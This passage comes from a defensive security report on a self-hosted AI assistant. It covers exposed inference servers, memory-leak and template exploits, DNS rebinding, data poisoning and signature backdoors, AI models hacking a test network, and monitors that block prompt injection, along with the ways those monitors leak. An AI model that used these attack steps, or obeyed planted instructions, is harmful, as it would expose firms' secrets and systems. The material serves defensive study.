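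## Can the serving software or the model file be attacked directly?

An outsider who can connect to the tender firm's inference server may be able to read the bid price even if the model resists planted instructions. The server holds the whole prompt, including the price, in memory while the model works on the estimator's question, and a flaw in the server software can expose that memory. Another outsider might tamper with the model file before the firm downloads it. The firm's claim about supplier emails assumes that neither attack has happened.

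### Servers that answer anyone

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, because it listens at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. To use it from other machines, an administrator can change this setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all of the computer's network connections. The interface it offers to other programs has no login, so anyone who can reach it can run, delete or install models and read their standing instructions.

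*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama servers reachable from the internet at some point during 293 days. Far fewer were reachable on any one day, since 36% of the servers appeared only once and a core of about 23,000 produced most sightings.

Nearly half of the servers advertised "tool calling", which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk when a server also lacks a login. But a stranger who found the tender firm's inference server could get the model to write tool calls but not run them, so they could not use the firm's email account. An exposed application is more dangerous. In The Hacker News, the security company Intruder describes more than 90 exposed programs for building AI agents, in sectors including government and finance, and says a visitor could have changed their workflows.

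Other scans used different methods, so their totals can't be compared. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% responded. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, and only 2% required a web login. The problem also seems to be growing. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that exposures rose by more than 60% in nine months. None of these figures shows what share of all self-hosted deployments is exposed, because a scan can't count the servers that a firewall hides.

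Outsiders have probably already used many of the open servers. On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet and read the list of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), it found entries that outsiders had probably created (Cornelißen, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, 2026). The most common were markers with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own internet address. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a bare IP address. Whoever controls the machine at that address then knows that the server accepts commands and can connect to outside machines.

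On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded paths to files, including files that hold passwords. The paths show which files the attackers wanted, but not whether they got them. The method resembles an attack on an old flaw that Ollama has fixed, and Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers were running. A list without such entries is also weak evidence that a server wasn't attacked, because an intruder can delete them.

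Rapid7 also found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model whose name ends in ":cloud". These models run on Ollama's computers, so an employee who picks one sends the prompt outside the firm. An operator can switch them off with a single setting.

Most known intruders want free computing power. The Hacker News reports that Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, traced a criminal service that looked for unprotected Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. The security company Sysdig found an attacker using a stranger's Ollama server to run a hacking tool. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three intruders who used decoy servers in much the same way between March and May 2026. At the tender firm, such an intruder could slow the assistant down in the week of the deadline but would probably have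 no interest in the firm's tender prices.

### A leak from the server's memory

A competitor who does want the price could have used Bleeding Llama, a flaw that the security company Cyera disclosed in May 2026. It is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News describes how the flaw works.

Ollama stores models in a format called GGUF. A GGUF file contains blocks of numbers and records the size of each block. When Ollama converted a model to a smaller version, it relied on the recorded size without checking that the file was that long. An attacker could upload a tiny file with an enormous recorded block size. Ollama would then read past the end of the file's data into the memory next to it and copy what was there into the new model.

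The neighbouring memory could contain passwords for other services, the assistant's standing instructions and other users' conversations. A final request made Ollama upload the new model to a server the attacker controlled. The attack took three requests and required no password. For the tender assistant, the copied memory might include the prompt with the steel quote and the bid price.

The firm's staff login would not have helped if the attacker could connect to Ollama directly, because only the application checks it. Blocking outbound traffic from the inference server would have stopped the upload to an outside address. But an attacker who already controlled an office computer might still have sent the model there.

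Ollama corrected the size check in version 0.17.1. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), that version came out on 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera published its findings. An operator who installed updates promptly was therefore safe from the flaw before most attackers could have learned of it. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, but Rapid7 later counted far fewer, so the number ever at risk is uncertain.

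### Keys that protect only some addresses

A login on the inference server itself keeps strangers out only if it covers every way in. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many people, can require a secret key with each request. According to its security documentation, it checks the key only at addresses on the server that begin with "/v1". It answers at other addresses without a key, including "/invocations", which runs the model in the same way as the protected addresses.

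vLLM can reject a request without a key at the usual address and still accept one at other addresses, so an administrator who tests only the usual address may wrongly conclude that the server is closed. The documentation recommends putting a reverse proxy, a separate program, in front of vLLM to pass on only requests to approved addresses. The tender firm could check its setup by sending a request without a key to every address the server offers.

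Docker, a common tool for running server software, can cause a similar mistake. Cornelißen notes that the example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the server reachable from other machines. Blocking the port with ufw, a widely used Linux firewall, doesn't help, because Docker routes traffic around it. Cornelißen suggests checking for exposure by requesting the model list from a different network, such as a phone's connection. He warns that a failed request doesn't prove the server is safe, since it may still be open at another address or port.

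### A picture or video as the attack

Attackers can exploit some flaws without access to the server's management functions, because the harmful part is in the content the model receives. vLLM had such a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it in early 2026. It affected servers running models that accept video.

In the first of the attack's two steps, the attacker sent vLLM a broken image. The software that opens images produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM sent that message back to the attacker. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory so that an attacker who overwrites something doesn't know where to aim. The leaked address cut the number of possible positions from about four billion to about eight. The attacker then sent a video whose frames made the decoding software write past the end of its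 allotted space. Combined with the leaked address, this could let the attacker run commands on the server.

The damage happened before the model received the picture, so the attack didn't depend on how the model interpreted it. Training a model to ignore planted instructions has no effect on such a flaw, and a text filter wouldn't detect it.

A supplier could email such a file to the tender firm, and an assistant that accepted video would pass it to the server. But the supplier would have trouble with the first step, because the error message containing the memory address goes to the firm's application, not to the supplier. Without that address, the supplier would have to guess, and a wrong guess would probably crash the server. So the main danger of a full takeover came from people who could send requests and read the replies. An operator whose staff never ask about videos can remove this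 route by not accepting them.

### When "local only" fails

A web page can reach Ollama on an employee's office computer even if a firewall blocks all connections from the internet, because the employee's browser is already behind the firewall. The security company Oasis Security showed this in August 2026 with NemoClaw, Nvidia's free software for running AI agents in a sandbox. NemoClaw can use Ollama to supply the model.

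Browsers normally stop a web page from reading data on other sites. They decide what counts as the same site partly by its name, but the owner of a name can change the numerical address that DNS gives for it. An attack called DNS rebinding exploits this:

1. The employee opens a page on the attacker's site.
2. The attacker changes the site's DNS entry so that its name points to 127.0.0.1, the employee's own computer.
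3. The page sends another request to the same name. The browser treats this as the page talking to its own site, but the request goes to Ollama.

Ollama has had a defence against this since 2024, when researchers at NCC Group found that web pages could reach it in the same way. Each request includes the name of the site it is meant for, and Ollama rejects requests with unexpected names. But Ollama skips this check when it listens on all network connections, and NemoClaw had set it to do so. The request also passed a second check, which compares the site a request came from with the site it is meant for, because both were the attacker's.

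The attacker could then rewrite the chat template that Ollama uses to build the model's input. Oasis Security's version added the attacker's text to every system message. The model therefore receives that text as part of the operator's instructions in every conversation, whereas a supplier who forges turn markers in an email only imitates those instructions. According to The Hacker News, the text stays there even when the application supplies its own system message. NemoClaw's sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can touch, but a manipulated model can still misuse whatever the sandbox allows.

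An operator who checks only the parameter file might miss a change to the template. Ollama stores the two separately, so the parameter file's hash would still match the one recorded during testing. The operator has to record and compare the template as well.

The researchers tested the full attack on a Mac with the Firefox browser, and nobody had reported a real case by 25 August. Accounts of the fix differ. Oasis Security's head of research said that Nvidia had fixed the problem on Mac and Linux but had only given Windows users a warning. Cross (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* that a version released on 10 August refuses to start one component if Ollama accepts outside connections. An operator can find out whether a particular computer is exposed by checking which address Ollama listens on.

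Rebinding can also point a name at another machine on the estimator's office network, such as the server that runs the tender firm's model. If the inference server accepts requests from any office computer without a login, a web page that an employee opens might be able to send it requests too. Requiring a key for requests from inside the building would stop this, because the attacker's page wouldn't have the key.

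### Files that run code

An attacker who gets the firm to install a tampered model doesn't need to find an open server. The crudest method is to put a program in the model file. Older PyTorch files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving data, which can store instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, which an attacker can write to do anything the server's account is allowed to do. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and labels, so an operator who accepts only safetensors files avoids this attack.

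A safer format doesn't protect against mistakes in the software that reads it. GGUF files aren't programs, but a false size in one caused Ollama's memory leak. Cross mentions a flaw in NeMo, Nvidia's software for building models, that let a model with a malicious design run code as soon as someone imported it.

Attackers can also use chat templates, because many are written in Jinja, a small programming language for filling in text. Serving software should run these templates in a restricted mode, but SGLang, an inference server similar to vLLM, didn't do so in its function for ranking documents by relevance. A model file with a malicious template could therefore run commands on the server when somebody used that function, according to CVE-2026-5760, a vulnerability notice from 2026.

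Even a template that can't run commands can add a sentence to the prompt. Developers usually release a large model in full precision, and other people publish compressed copies that fit on cheaper machines. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model versions on exposed Ollama servers were in heavily compressed 4-bit formats. Someone publishing such a copy could leave the parameters alone and change the template so that the model recommends a certain supplier. A template is short and readable, so the operator can compare it line by line with the developer's original.

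Updates to the server software carry the same kind of risk. Researchers at the security company Striga found that Ollama's Windows program didn't check the digital signatures that show whether its updates came from Ollama. An attacker who could interfere with the update connection could replace the update with another program and use a second flaw to make Windows run it at every login. Ollama had not fixed either flaw when Striga published them, more than 90 days after reporting them.

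The Hacker News passes on advice to turn off automatic updates until Ollama fixes the Windows program. This conflicts with the usual advice to update quickly. Version 0.17.1, for example, fixed the memory leak but also had the faulty updater. An operator who turns off automatic updates has to download each new version by hand and check its signature before installing it.

### Hidden behaviour in the parameters

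A backdoor in the parameters is harder to find than a malicious program or template. Its trigger, the text that activates it, could be an unusual reference number at the end of a steel quote. The number would look harmless to the estimator and to any filter because it contains no instruction.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in two ways. The first is to train a popular model further and publish the result under an attractive name. This gives the attacker full control over what the model learns, but they have to persuade the firm to download that copy. The second is to poison the text the original developer trains the model on, for instance by publishing web pages that the developer is likely to collect.

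A study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, announced in October 2025, suggests that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for all of them, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that a poisoner needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would put the largest models out of reach.

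Each poisoned document contained some normal text, the trigger and then a run of random words. The trained models produced nonsense whenever the trigger appeared in their input. At the tender firm, that would disrupt the assistant but wouldn't reveal the price. A backdoor that makes a model look up a number and send it to an outsider is more complicated, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for that. It also doesn't cover models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Even so, one person could create 250 web pages, so the size of a developer's training collection offers little protection.

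### Can a scan find a backdoor?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be found efficiently. Its first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer modifies an ordinary model *f* to make a second model *f′*, which checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, *f′* gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as *f*.

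To find an input on which *f* and *f′* differ, a tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no practical computer can do. A million ordinary tender questions would all get unaltered answers, and the attacker could still change the answer to almost any question by adding a valid signature.

An operator with the model file has an advantage over a tester without it, because the backdoor's signature check might be visible in the parameters. For an operator who can inspect the parameters, the proof covers only models built by a method that starts from random numbers. It shows how to choose those numbers so that nobody can efficiently distinguish them from honestly chosen ones, provided that a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts think. The result rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of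 model. But language models are built differently, so it leaves open how well scanners can detect the backdoors that people actually plant in them.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), reports some progress in detecting backdoors. Their scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor. When given only the opening markers of a conversation, these models often repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments and looks for phrases that change the model's output and internal activity in a characteristic way. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, and the researchers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

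The scanner needs the model file, which a self-hosting operator has. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might miss a backdoor that makes the model write a different tool call for each firm. If a scan finds a likely backdoor, the operator has a good reason to reject the model, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

A matching checksum doesn't rule out a backdoor either. A checksum is a hash that the publisher posts alongside the file, and a match shows that the operator's copy is the same as the published one, so it wasn't damaged or tampered with during the download. But if the file already contained a backdoor when the publisher calculated the checksum, the checksum will still match. The publisher may not know about the backdoor, since poisoned web pages in the training data can affect an honest developer's model.

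Downloading directly from a well-known developer is still sensible, because it rules out everyone who might have altered a copy afterwards. The tender firm could then state a narrower assumption, that the developer did not plant a backdoor and that nobody successfully poisoned the training data, but it has no test that could confirm this.

### A network break-in for $168

An outsider who can't reach the inference server from the internet might first break into the firm's network. Until recently, this took skilled people a long time, and a medium-sized construction firm could hope that nobody would make the effort. In December 2026, AISI reported that AI models can now do much of this work.

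AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network had separate areas for office work, administration and research, and defences such as a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. A model had to get administrator control of the Windows machines in the research area, starting without a username or password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

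Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, devised experiments to test those theories, and wrote or repaired their own tools.

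The test differed from a real attack in several ways, and most of the differences helped the models.

| Condition in the test | Compared with an attack on a real firm |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking | Easier than using the public versions |
| Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier than a firm with an alert security team |
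| A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services directly | Easier than starting from outside |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users | Different from most firms; could help or hinder |
| No human guided the models | Harder than an attack with an expert in charge |

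Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

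The starting position matters most for the tender firm. Because of the router mistake, the test provides little evidence of how easily a model could get in from the internet. It is closer to an attack by someone who has already taken over one office computer, perhaps through a fraudulent email. If a firm treats its internal network as safe and lets any machine on it query the model without a key, it is relying on the same kind of barrier that the models overcame.

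An attacker who reached this point would not need the assistant, because administrator control of the firm's Windows machines would probably be enough to open the bid file directly. Running the model in-house keeps the bid price away from a provider, but the price is only as safe as the rest of the firm's network.

For now, the public versions of the strongest models have safeguards and their providers watch for misuse, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model faces neither obstacle. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, though it cautioned that this gap might not hold for the most recent advances. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027.

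Haigh advises organisations to disconnect from the internet any service that doesn't need it, to fix vulnerabilities within hours, and to watch continuously for suspicious activity. A small firm may not have the staff for the last two, but it can still put the inference server on a separate part of the network where only the assistant's application can connect to it. A stolen office computer or a malicious web page then has no direct route to the server.

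## Can a design stay safe when the model is fooled?

Even if the tender assistant's model obeys the hidden line in the steel quote every time, the software around it can keep the bid price inside the firm by refusing to run the tool call that would send it out. David C recommends designing for this case by limiting the system's actions with ordinary code. He advises developers to expect a successful injection to do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

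The steel supplier has no right to open the firm's files or send email in its name. Under the rule, an assistant that has read the supplier's quote loses those rights too, so the hidden line can't achieve anything. But then the assistant can't compare the quote with the bid, which is what the estimator asked for. Much of the research on secure designs aims to keep the rule's protection while letting the assistant do more of its work.

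### A rule from the 1970s

The privilege rule resembles one that K. J. Biba proposed in 1977 to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. In Biba's model, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the data's level, and no program may change anything above its own level. An assistant that has read a supplier's email therefore drops to the supplier's level and may no longer authorise an important action, such as sending a letter in the firm's name. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses Biba's model to compare modern defences.

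Biba's model protects data against corruption, not disclosure. It would still let the assistant read the bid file after reading the email, because reading the file doesn't corrupt it. To keep the price secret, the firm has to treat every email and web request as an action that needs authority, or add separate rules about secrecy.

Some part of the system also has to enforce the rules. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks each access against a policy. It has to be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering and small enough for people to verify. A language model with billions of parameters is too large to verify, so the monitor should be ordinary code. In the tender assistant, it would sit between the model and its tools.

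Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers an agent that alters or deletes files without sending anything out.

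An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session, provided the change blocks the attack. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The tender assistant could likewise read the quote, lose its email and web tools, and only then open the bid file. The estimator would get the comparison, but a planted line could still make it wrong. Meta states that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

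### Two models and a fixed plan

Another way to let the assistant work with the quote is to divide the job between two models, which Willison calls the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools and can only return an answer. If the hidden line fools the quarantined model, that model still can't fetch a web page.

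The answer can still contain a secret. If the quarantined model receives both the email and the bid file, the hidden line can make it include the price in its answer, and the privileged model may then send that answer to the supplier. Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a small formal version of the pattern leaks this way.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, addresses this with labels. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe its main parts. For the estimator's question about the steel quote, it would work roughly as follows:

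1. The privileged model receives the question and a description of the tools. It writes a complete program that finds the supplier's email, opens the bid file, extracts the steel price from the email, compares it with the bid and displays the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may receive it.
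3. To extract the steel price, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns a number.
4. The comparison depends on both the email and the bid file, so its result carries the restrictions of both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. The result may appear on the estimator's screen but may not go into an email to the supplier.

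The hidden line can't add a web request to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the email. The line can still make the quarantined model return the wrong steel price.

### Labels and rules for ordinary agents

CaMeL requires the operator to rebuild the assistant around CaMeL's interpreter. Most agents choose each step after receiving the result of the last one, rather than writing a whole program in advance. FIDES, another 2025 system, adds labels to this kind of loop.

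FIDES keeps two labels for everything the planning model has received so far, one for trust and one for secrecy. Each new item can only lower the trust label or raise the secrecy label. After the model reads the supplier's email, its context counts as untrusted, and after it reads the bid file, the context also counts as secret. When the model calls a tool to fetch a web page, the monitor checks the labels of the context and the address against the policy for web requests. The monitor blocks the call because the call may have been prompted by an untrusted source and may carry a secret. FIDES can also give outside text to a quarantined model, so that the main model's context stays trusted for longer.

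Progent, also from 2025, applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task requires. It checks the name and values of each tool call against a list of rules. For the tender assistant, a rule might permit email only to the firm's own staff, or web requests only to one publisher of steel prices. Progent can also have a language model write rules for each request and revise them as the task proceeds. Ordinary code still does the checking, but an attacker might fool the model that writes the rules.

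According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can run as a proxy, a program that intercepts tool calls, so an operator can add it without rewriting the agent. But it doesn't track where the values in a call came from. If a rule permits email to the steel supplier, Progent has no general way to detect that "Our ref. 4180000" contains the bid total.

### The cost in finished work

Developers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs fixed attacks on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests. They also report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output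 text as the undefended agent, so a self-hosting firm would need more processor time to run it.

Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. They cite a similar fall for TypeGuard, which checks an agent's program before running it. Girrens and Wang found the same with their own system, SPA, which fixes a plan in advance and tracks labels through it.

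| System and tasks | Successful attacks with checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 0 of 231 completed runs | 67% | 38% |
| TypeGuard, messaging (cited by Garby and colleagues) | 0 of 105 | 71% | 38% |
| SPA, AgentDojo (Girrens and Wang) | 0% | 53% | 29% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's 77%, because the models, tasks and starting points differ. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss to plans in which an important action uses outside content, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice. The checks reject such plans whether or not anyone has tampered with the content.

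How much the tender firm loses would therefore depend on what it asks the assistant to do. A request to summarize a quote only requires displaying text, so it should usually succeed. A request to answer the supplier's questions would often fail.

### A theorem about secrets

A test can show that certain attacks failed, but a proof can cover every possible wording of an email. Garby and colleagues give such a proof for LLMbda, a small programming language for AI agents that they introduced in February 2026. Every value in an LLMbda program carries a label for trust and secrecy, and every operation passes the labels on.

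The theorem builds on noninterference, the property that changing a secret does not change anything an outsider can observe. A language model's output is partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. When the same program runs with two different bid prices, μ₀ and μ₁ are the probabilities of each publicly visible outcome. Under the theorem, there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, that is at least as large as both μ₀ and μ₁ for every outcome. If the program always finishes, μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and an outsider learns nothing about the price. If the program sometimes stops early or runs forever, whether it finishes may reveal something about the price.

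A stronger version holds even when an attacker writes all the untrusted input. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both versions. The proof applies to the same interpreter that runs the agents, rather than to a paper design that separate software implements. But it assumes that the operator has labelled each source correctly and that every tool that sends information out checks the labels. It also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, although real mail servers and websites are outside it.

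Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each. They used three models and repeated every combination three times, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

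Randori could do that task only by "endorsing" the file, which means relabelling its contents as trusted. The label check then allowed the payment. When the researchers removed endorsement, they blocked the attack, but Randori could no longer do some legitimate tasks. The two failures don't contradict the theorem, which covers the protection of secrets and allows endorsement to weaken the protection of actions.

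The other 1,294 results are weaker evidence than they look. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. Even in the harder cases, CaMeL running on one of the models resisted 138 of 141 attacks with its label checks turned off. The benchmark's fixed attacks therefore did little to test the labels, and the main reason to trust them is the proof.

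### Withdrawing the tools

In November 2026, Dongol proved a result about a fence, a monitor that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads outside content. The result doesn't require a label on every value.

The proof compares two agents with the same plan and monitor. The first agent's model follows planted instructions, and the second's never does. Suppose that as soon as an agent reads outside text, the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Then for every run of the first agent, there is a run of the second with the same secrets and outside text in which the attacker receives exactly the same messages. The injection therefore reveals nothing to the attacker that the task itself would not.

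This "fence theorem" doesn't forbid the task from disclosing information. If the firm's plan is to send suppliers the address of the building site, both agents send it, and the theorem doesn't count that as a leak. It applies under these conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything from outside, and ordinary code carries it out.
- Every tool call and every outside read goes through the monitor, which withdraws the tools before the text reaches the model.
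- Each injection causes a single tool call. It doesn't run a longer program that changes values the plan will use later.
- The timing of the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies, although the content of the call may include any secret.
- The attacker observes only the content and order of the messages that get out. Refused calls, delays and the answer on the user's screen must not reveal anything.
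- No tool gives the attacker a chance to choose a reply after receiving a query, as a search engine run by the attacker would.

The condition about the screen rules out a chat window that loads outside images. The proof checker Isabelle verified the theorem for runs that end. A version for agents that run indefinitely also requires that the model does not keep obeying injections forever.

For the steel quote, the application could use a fixed plan that opens the bid file, reads the supplier's email and displays a comparison. When the monitor allows the plan to read the email, it also withdraws every tool the model can call. The model follows the hidden line and tries to fetch a web address containing the price. The monitor blocks the request, and the estimator still gets the comparison.

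With this protection, the assistant can't answer the email it has just read. If the supplier asks for a delivery date, the assistant can't reply because the fence has withdrawn the tool it needs. It also can't look up current steel prices after opening the quote. These losses don't affect the theorem's result, because the agent that never obeys injections loses the same tools. A monitor that refused every call would satisfy the theorem too, so the firm has to check separately that the assistant can still do its job.

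The timing of withdrawing and restoring tools also matters. Dongol shows that if a plan withdraws the email tool only after the model has read the email and then a secret, the model can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Restoring tools can create a similar risk. Suppose the estimator reads the comparison and then types "Now email the architect" in the same conversation. If the application restores the email tool while the supplier's message is still in the prompt, the model could follow the hidden line and misuse the tool. The application should first start a new session with none of the old text in the prompt or in the assistant's memory.

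A firm can still send some automatic replies if it allows one email per session and has the plan send an acknowledgement before opening the quote. An injection in the quote would then have no email left to use. If the plan opened the quote first, the injection could use the one email to send the price, and the monitor would then refuse the acknowledgement.

Another option, based on an example from Garby and colleagues, is to have a quarantined model sort each email into one of a few categories and have ordinary code send a standard reply. With eight categories, the supplier's text can influence the choice by at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), and it can't add a word to the reply. If the sorting model never receives the bid file, its choice can't depend on the price. Because the email tool has to remain available, this option relies on keeping the two models separate and not on the fence.

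### Approving a tool or a message

An employee could also approve each reply, but it matters what the approval covers. Suppose the estimator approves one use of the email tool. The model follows the hidden line and emails the bid price before sending the planned reply. The monitor allows this because the estimator approved one email, and then refuses the planned reply because the assistant has used up the approval.

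Dongol proves that approving the exact message prevents this. The estimator approves specific words to a specific recipient and the monitor blocks anything else, so an injected call gets through only if it sends a message the estimator has already approved. The attacker receives only the approved replies, provided the model eventually stops obeying injections.

An attacker who can time the messages can still learn a little. If a secret is identical to the approved reply, an injected attempt to send the secret succeeds, and the reply arrives slightly early. This hardly matters when the secret is a bid price and the approved reply is an ordinary letter.

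The proof assumes the approved message can be trusted, which is harder to guarantee in an office. The model may have drafted the reply after reading the supplier's email, and the estimator may approve "Our ref. 4180000" without recognising the bid total. The monitor would then correctly send what the estimator approved. The approval window should at least show the full message and the recipient, since a summary by the same model could hide the problem.

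Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. Narisetty and colleagues point to approval fatigue and note that an attacker can try to persuade the person as well as the model. Neither measures how often this happens, but it seems likely to get worse as requests increase. The software can also fail before the person does. In the products PromptArmor examined, weak approval steps let data out.

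A firm could limit approval requests by letting the assistant read and summarise without approval and asking an employee to approve only messages that leave the firm. The employee would then back up an automatic search for the bid total, because the search can miss a disguised price.

### When the labels are wrong

A label protects the price only if the label is correct. Most designs treat the user's own message as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that outside text a user pastes into the message is then wrongly labelled as trusted.

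Software can also lose labels. The deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could treat untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer string. It is safer to treat unlabeled data as both untrusted and secret by default, though this will block more legitimate work.

The tender firm's document store is a particular problem, because an application could easily label everything in it as internal, including text from suppliers. Girrens and Wang designed SPA to keep the original label on every stored result. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. The planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice, and the account number keeps its untrusted label when the agent retrieves it.

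For an existing archive, the firm would have to work out who wrote each document. It could start by labeling everything as outside text, then let staff mark the few files they know are their own, such as the bid itself.

### Leaks through choices and repetition

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, based on an example that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. Adapted to the tender price, it uses two yes-or-no values, A and B, which both start as "yes" and carry no secret label:

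1. If the bid is above £4 million, set A to "no".
2. If A is "yes", set B to "no".
3. If B is "yes", send the competitor an email.

When the bid is above £4 million, the first line changes A, and CaMeL labels A as secret. The program then skips the second line, so B stays "yes" without a secret label, and the email goes out. When the bid is lower, B becomes "no" and no email goes out. The competitor learns whether the bid is above £4 million, even though every email passes the label check.

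CaMeL can also retry a program after an error, and the code that manages retries is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. A seven-digit price contains less than 24 bits, so a few dozen attempts could reveal it.

An outsider who only sends email would struggle to exploit these flaws, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the email. The flaws matter more for the operator's security claim. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated other side channels (leaks through effects such as errors) and described formal proof as important future work. LLMbda's theorem rules out the leak through A and B. Its agent also practises in a simulated environment before the real run, so it doesn't need to retry with real secrets.

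A quarantined model can create a similar leak even in an ordinary program. If it receives both the quote and the bid file, a hidden line can make its answer depend on the price. The program may then use that answer to choose between two standard letters. Dongol proves that CaMeL's normal labels miss a leak of this type. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close the leak by labelling values according to the conditions that led to them.

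### False values in a correct plan

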